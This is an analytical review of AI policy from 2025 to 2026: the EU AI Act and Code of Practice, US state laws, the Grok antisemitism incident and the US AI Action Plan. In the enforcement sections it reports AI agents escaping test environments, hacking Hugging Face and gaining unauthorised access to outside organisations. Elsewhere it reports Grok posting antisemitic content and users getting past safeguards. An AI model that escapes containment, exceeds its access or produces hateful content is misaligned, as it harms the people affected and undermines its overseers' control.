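- **US companies:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and Writer
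- **Other companies:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Linagora, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In its announcement, the company said that it "supports AI safety", as The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported. It objected to the rest, calling the copyright provisions overreach. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

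Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, three days after issue 59 came out. He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the Act, and would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe. The complaint about uncertainty is odd, since the Code is meant to reduce it. Kaplan didn't identify in his post which measures went too far, but his objection about scope has some basis, because the Code contains detailed duties, such as access for outside evaluators, that the Act doesn't spell out.

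The forecast was right about most of the leading American developers and about Mistral, Europe's best-known developer. It was less accurate about the industry as a whole, because Meta and large Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't on the list of signatories. Signing also doesn't guarantee compliance, which only enforcement can test.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as planned. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Detailed rules on how the Commission gains access to a model and conducts cases that may end in a fine took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's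 *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The EU postponed other parts of the Act through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law delayed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027 and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It did not change the provisions on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Heuking (2026).

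The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office wanted to know how some of the most advanced developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. The office also asked about access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none, although the Act requires these summaries.

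In October Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). A company that refuses to sign the Code is therefore still subject to the AI Office's authority.

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

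Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. But the Code's signatories accept that they should manage risk throughout a model's life, including during development, and its security measures include isolating models so that they can't copy themselves to outside systems. If the lawyers who favour a wide exemption are right, the voluntary Code covers a danger that the binding law doesn't, and the Commission would find it hard to punish a company for breaking that commitment.

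The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026). Uuk's report, published on 24 November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also described an open letter in which three civil-society groups urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups were mainly worried that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. In the imagined release above, for example, the company sets the risk tiers, runs most of the tests and writes the report.

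### The American laws that followed

Katzke also predicted that, because frontier companies were very likely to follow the Code, similar legislation in the US "may no longer be a priority for AI safety". A reasonable argument for this is that a company that has tested a model and written a safety report for the EU can use the same work everywhere, so Americans could benefit from European rules without passing their own.

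But American state legislators kept passing AI laws. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, eleven weeks after the forecast. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December after negotiating changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with its own law in 2026.

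| | AI Act and the Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Summaries, where needed to manage systemic risk | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

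The EU's fines are far larger than those in the state laws and its testing rules are more detailed, but SB 53 makes large developers publish their frameworks, so journalists and researchers can check whether a company keeps to its own plan. Under the Code, a company gives its full reports to the AI Office and publishes summaries only where they help to manage systemic risk. SB 53 also binds Meta, which had rejected the Code, and lets the state attorney general sue. It gives employees who report catastrophic risks legal protection from retaliation, whereas the Code contains only a promise by the signatories not to retaliate and otherwise relies on Europe's general whistleblower law.

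SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. After the incidents of summer 2026, which happened during testing, this requirement looks more important than it did when Newsom signed the law.

New York's shorter deadline and new oversight office, within its financial regulator, make the state better able to respond to an accident. The Illinois vote showed that such rules had support beyond the two coastal states, even while the White House was trying to override state laws.

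Bertuzzi reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code, so a safety policy that depended on EU enforcement would also have been vulnerable to trade disputes. The forecast was hedged with "may" but was still poor. The same issue included a news item on Wiener adding transparency measures to SB 53, but Katzke didn't consider what that bill would give Americans that the Code could not.

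### What Grok posted

On 8 July 2025, two days before the Code came out, Grok's account on X began posting antisemitic replies. It suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind hatred of white people. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with this, it recommended Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a robotic Hitler in a 1990s video game. xAI deleted many of the posts and stopped the account from replying in text. The next day a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, which had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan among others.

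xAI apologised on 12 July for what it called "horrific behavior". It said that an update late on 7 July, California time, had brought back old instructions by mistake, and that these had been active for 16 hours. The company said that the fault lay in the code around the chatbot and not in the underlying language model.

To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, experiments in which they remove parts of a system to see what changes. They blamed three instructions to Grok: the line about offending politically correct people that Katzke had quoted, one to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its answer, and one to reply like a human and keep the answer engaging.

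According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritise engaging answers over its other rules, so when a thread already contained hate speech, it matched the tone instead of refusing. xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing software.

### What the explanation left out

The historian Angus Johnston pointed out that Grok itself introduced the bigotry in one of the most widely shared examples. Nobody in the thread had posted anything bigoted before, and Grok continued even though several users objected, so copying other people's tone can't explain that case.

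xAI's public prompt had also contained a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company deleted this line on 8 July, but it wasn't among the three instructions in the apology. Since xAI had added it on purpose only days before, the omission made the incident look more accidental than it may have been. The company published no results from its experiments, so outsiders couldn't check how much each instruction had contributed.

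xAI also did not explain why its safeguards had failed again. In May 2025, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised stricter reviews of such changes and round-the-clock monitoring. Seven weeks later, these safeguards did not stop another change to Grok's instructions, and the resulting posts continued for much of a day.

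The newsletter's two sentences identified the most important instruction and quoted it accurately. But Katzke's "perhaps unintentionally" repeated xAI's defence without attribution. Katzke also left out the incident in May and the instructions about tone and engagement, which made up most of xAI's explanation. That was a missed opportunity for a newsletter about AI safety, because a few lines of text had changed the behaviour of a chatbot with a large audience and xAI's tests hadn't detected the problem.

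### Whether the Code would have covered it

The incident happened before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began and before xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter. Even if both had been in place, the Code would probably have had only limited effect.

The chapter applies to models, while xAI traced the fault to the surrounding system. Samwald and colleagues partly closed this gap by requiring companies to take foreseeable features of the system into account, include the system prompt in the Model Report, and update the report if a change undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release. An accidental change, as xAI described this one, would not trigger that requirement.

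The Code lists hateful and radicalising content among the examples companies should consider. But a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a chatbot doesn't need those to post antisemitic abuse. Microsoft's Tay, a much simpler chatbot, did so in 2016. The 15-day reporting duty might have applied if the posts had breached EU laws protecting fundamental rights, though xAI could have disputed this.

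The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is a better fit because it requires X to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content on its service. With Grok, one company makes both the model and the system built on it. The AI Omnibus has since clarified the AI Office's role in such cases, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

Regulators took stronger action over Grok's images than over its antisemitic posts. Around the start of 2026, users got Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children, which spread on X. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features. By August xAI was fighting Minnesota's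 "nudify" ban in court.

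## The AI Action Plan and the newsletter's objections to it

### How the plan works

President Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office. His order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security 180 days to write a plan that would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio held these posts when the plan came out in July.

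The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) came out on 23 July and has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Each pillar consists of short sections on topics such as chip factories or biosecurity. Each section gives a paragraph or two of reasoning, then lists recommended actions, many of which name the agency that should lead. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by a Washington research institute, counts 103 recommendations.

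The plan is not a law, puts no duties on private companies and has no budget of its own. But Trump signed three executive orders on the same day, and federal agencies do have to follow those:

- The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) speeds up permits for data centres and their power supply.
- The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) restricts which large language models agencies may buy.
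- The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) sets up a programme to help American companies sell complete AI packages abroad.

Katzke mentioned the orders in issue 60 but didn't describe them, although two of them bear directly on the newsletter's objections.

### The safety measures

The Center for AI Safety listed eight sections of the plan as relevant to safety. The plan assigns much of the work in them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The table is based on the archived full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

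| Area | Who should act | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | The Pentagon's research agency DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | Start a research programme on understanding models, controlling them and making them resist attacks |
| Evaluations | NIST, including CAISI | Publish guidelines for agencies that test AI systems, and meet researchers at least twice a year |
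| National security risks | CAISI, with developers and expert agencies | Test frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, and foreign models for hidden backdoors |
| Infrastructure cybersecurity | Department of Homeland Security | Set up a centre for sharing information about AI security threats |
| Secure design | Defense Department and the intelligence director's office | Refine military AI guidance and publish an assurance standard for intelligence agencies |
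| Incident response | NIST, including CAISI, with industry | Add AI to the standards and methods that incident response teams use |
| Biosecurity | The White House science office, for data sharing | Make federally funded institutions use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers, and help suppliers share data on suspicious customers |
| Chip exports | Commerce Department, with White House offices | Explore using location features to check that advanced chips are not in countries of concern |

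Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio justified the interpretability research on military grounds. They wrote that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to rely on AI where lives are at stake.

The biosecurity section is the most demanding of the eight. Companies that make custom DNA for laboratories can screen orders and refuse to make part of a dangerous pathogen. The plan calls for enforcing a screening requirement instead of relying on "voluntary attestation".

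Location checks address chip smuggling. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* noted that week that a Financial Times investigation had found that smugglers took at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips into China within a few months. Katzke's statement that the plan "proposes location verification" is slightly too strong, because the plan only recommends exploring it.

None of the eight sections requires AI companies to test models before releasing them, whereas the EU's AI Act already contained such a duty for the most advanced models. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out that better evaluation methods are useful only if companies use them. Katzke didn't mention this limitation.

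### State laws and federal money

The plan says that federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but that the government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws". It then makes a narrower recommendation, that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related money and limit funding if the state's rules could make that funding less effective. It also recommends that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) examine whether state AI laws interfere with its work.

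Katzke objected that what counts as "burdensome" depends on who is asked, particularly if frontier AI companies are answering. That is a fair objection to the wording, but Katzke quoted only the plan's general statement and not its narrower recommendation. Katzke also opened by saying that the plan "does not want state AI legislation". This is hard to reconcile with the plan's protection for prudent laws.

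Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, made the best case for the passage on the day it appeared, in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025). He noted that significant AI-related federal funding for states was hard to find, so agencies had little to withhold. He also doubted that the FCC's authority over telecommunications could support broad preemption, and he thought it sensible not to fund a project in a state whose rules would defeat the project's purpose.

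This reply worked only as long as the government read "AI-related" narrowly. In December 2025, Trump's order against state AI laws threatened broadband grants, which are not AI funding. So Katzke was right to worry about vague wording, even though no state lost money under the plan itself.

### The definition of ideological bias

The plan recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It also recommends that agencies buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The reasoning is that AI should pursue truth and not a social agenda, because people increasingly get their information from it.

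Katzke accepted that objectivity could be a good aim but warned that officials could use the policy to promote an ideology of their own.

The procurement order addresses part of this worry. It applies only to what the government buys, and in it Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. A company can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. The order also describes a real failure in which an AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures.

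But DEI is the only ideology the order names, and its definition of DEI includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A company can't tell how officials would treat a right-leaning model. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, raised a similar concern in a statement reprinted in Iyer's *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). Grok had written in May 2025 that xAI tried to train it to appeal to the right, and Markey complained that congressional Republicans stayed silent. A chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence, but his concern about equal treatment is reasonable.

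Katzke's objection to the definition holds, but it is weaker as a prediction of harm because disclosure is a light requirement. Disclosure could even be useful, since a published system prompt lets outsiders look for instructions like the ones xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

### Open-weight models

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio gave several reasons for supporting open-weight models. Startups can use them without depending on one supplier, businesses and governments can keep sensitive data on their own computers, and academics can study the weights directly. If American open models became a global standard, the United States would also gain influence abroad.

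As Katzke acknowledged, the plan mostly offered computing resources to academics, who are unlikely to build frontier models. The worry about dangerous releases is therefore a weak objection to the plan as written.

The plan also has a weakness that Katzke missed. It leaves the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer", and a developer who releases a model's weights can't take them back once others have downloaded them. CAISI could test the model first if the developer agreed, but the plan gives nobody the power to stop the release, whatever the result.

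### Exporting the technology stack

The plan calls for selling the "full AI technology stack" (chips, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", because countries that can't buy American AI would turn to rivals. According to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025), officials had argued internally over whether to spread American technology or restrict it for security reasons, and those who wanted to spread it won.

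Katzke wrote that the plan "forgoes AI nonproliferation". The Biden administration had set strict rules on which countries could buy which chips, and Trump had rescinded them. Katzke argued that dangerous capabilities could reach malicious actors if the buying countries lacked strong security standards.

"Forgoes" is wrong, however, because the plan does contain security conditions. Export deals have to meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". Under the White House order, each package must include measures to secure its models and comply with export controls and rules on end users. The plan also has separate sections on tightening chip controls, one of which Katzke had praised a few paragraphs earlier.

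The more careful version of the argument still holds, because neither document specifies how strong the security must be. A data centre abroad could meet a weak standard and still be easy to steal from. Whether this happens depends on which packages the Commerce Department approves. According to the Wilson Center, the department had received 78 applications by 27 August 2026 but had not publicly named any priority packages.

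### The race for dominance

The plan's introduction compares AI to the space race and describes it as an opportunity that is "ours to seize, or to lose". It predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

Katzke took this line to mean that Americans must either dominate AI or give up its benefits, and called that argument misleading because electricity and the internet helped people far beyond the countries that developed them. Katzke thought Washington's real motive was the balance of power with China, and that the United States should manage this competition instead of only speeding it up.

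The point about electricity holds for consumers, since a patient in Ohio could benefit from a drug discovered with French or Chinese AI. But it doesn't answer the plan's claim about military power, which depends on being ahead of a rival. The White House was open about this motive, and the plan begins with a statement by Trump that mentions "the global balance of power".

Katzke's better argument is that racing creates risks of its own, but the newsletter gave it only half a sentence and didn't name any of those risks. One obvious risk is that companies and governments cut back on testing when they fear falling behind. The plan doesn't propose any agreement with China to reduce that pressure. Its section on international bodies is about countering Chinese influence in them.

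### How other groups judged the plan

Katzke called the safety policies "a great step in the right direction" and much better than the administration's earlier rhetoric had suggested. Other groups concerned with severe AI risks were also pleased, though more guarded. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that the plan was "cautiously promising". Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute praised some parts in almost the same words as Katzke, but called the plan as a whole "at best a start" and regretted that it didn't explicitly discuss losing control of AI.

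Civil liberties and consumer groups were much more critical. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology liked the plan's support for evaluations and open models but found the plan "highly unbalanced" because it largely failed to address the ways AI could harm people. In *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), the privacy group EPIC highlighted a recommendation, which Katzke left out, that the Federal Trade Commission review investigations and orders from the Biden years and try to change or cancel those that "unduly burden AI innovation". EPIC thought this put business interests ahead of consumer protection. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said that "Big Tech interests" had written the plan.

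These groups were partly judging the plan on different issues. The safety groups had expected almost nothing on catastrophic risk, and the plan spent several pages on it. The critics were looking for protection against harms such as biased lending or hiring software, but the plan called for deregulation.

In *Understanding the US AI Action Plan*, Partnership on AI welcomed the plan's sections on evaluation but wanted independent bodies to check whether private AI systems are safe. The plan did not provide for such checks.

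"Great" was too generous a word for a list of recommendations without funding. Bullock liked the same sections as Katzke but began by warning that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out, and the newsletter should have included a similar warning.

### What agencies had done a year later

The Wilson Center checked public evidence up to 27 August 2026 and judged 7 of the 103 recommendations complete, 54 partly implemented and 9 in progress. It could not verify the other 33. It counted a recommendation as complete if an agency had produced the document or programme the plan asked for, whether or not the programme had worked.

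Model testing made the most progress among the safety measures. CAISI published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to assess the hacking abilities of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. The public record doesn't yet show how agencies use these results.

Progress on biosecurity was much worse. A screening framework from 2024 already applied to federally funded research, but it relied on suppliers attesting that they followed the rules. The auditors did not find the new enforcement mechanism or the system for sharing data about suspicious customers, though some of the work may not be public.

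In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own technology for verifying the location of chips, the Center for AI Safety reported. The AI Action Plan may have added to the pressure on the company, because Senator Tom Cotton had cited it in support of a bill on chip location.

The plan also gets credit for some work that was already under way. The Energy Department, for instance, identified 16 possible federal sites for data centres in April 2025, three months before the plan recommended finding such sites.

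### Chip sales to China

The administration's largest decisions on chips went against the plan's reasoning. In the section on export controls, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio called keeping advanced computing power from adversaries a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". That same month, the White House reversed its April restriction on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Sacks said this would stop the Chinese company Huawei from dominating its home market, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter*. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the decision.

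The Center for AI Safety put the H20 sale in issue 60's news list, along with a Reuters report that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 of the chips to meet Chinese demand. Katzke didn't connect the sale to the plan, though it would have been a useful test of the export-control section that the lead story praised.

In December 2025 the government went further and cleared Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% fee on each sale. The H200 has about six times the processing power of the H20, which was deliberately weakened. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that such sales keep China dependent on American technology. Critics at the Heritage Foundation replied that China's chip industry would keep growing anyway, while the imports directly improved the country's AI. The critics have the stronger case, because China can use American chips to train models now and still replace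 them with its own later.

The Wilson Center wrote in August 2026 that the administration had yet to make major changes to Biden-era controls on advanced chips. This is compatible with the H200 decision because the H200 sales go through a licensing process, so the government can allow more exports without rewriting the controls.

### From model tests to the White House Accord

Federal safety policy moved much faster in 2026 than in the plan's first months, mostly in response to events. In March, Anthropic's leaders told the White House that its new Mythos system was an "unstoppable weapon", according to people in the discussions cited by the Wilson Center. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early versions of their models for CAISI to test before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June, the administration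 temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's system after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards.

The plan recommended testing frontier models in partnership with developers and kept CAISI in place to do the work, so it deserves some credit for the agreements of May 2026. But the agreements came ten months after the plan's release, which suggests that the new models' abilities did more to bring the companies and the government together.

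On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Officials discussed it with the leading companies on 4 August, after AI agents had broken into outside systems that summer. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish the details. In September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy is a serious flaw in such a system, because outsiders can't check whether the tests are strict or whether officials treat all companies alike.

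Trump signed the White House Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the president's new AI task force, under intelligence director Jay Clayton, told AI companies to report incidents.

The accord's promises at first had no deadlines. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the first ones, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Control standards and board reviews have January deadlines, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs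 will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

The 2025 plan did not require outside auditors, so the accord begins to fill the gap that Partnership on AI had identified. But the accord is nonbinding, and a company that misses the December deadline faces no penalty. In *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote that the plan's emphasis on national security looked prescient, but that the White House had since departed from the plan in dealing with security weaknesses.
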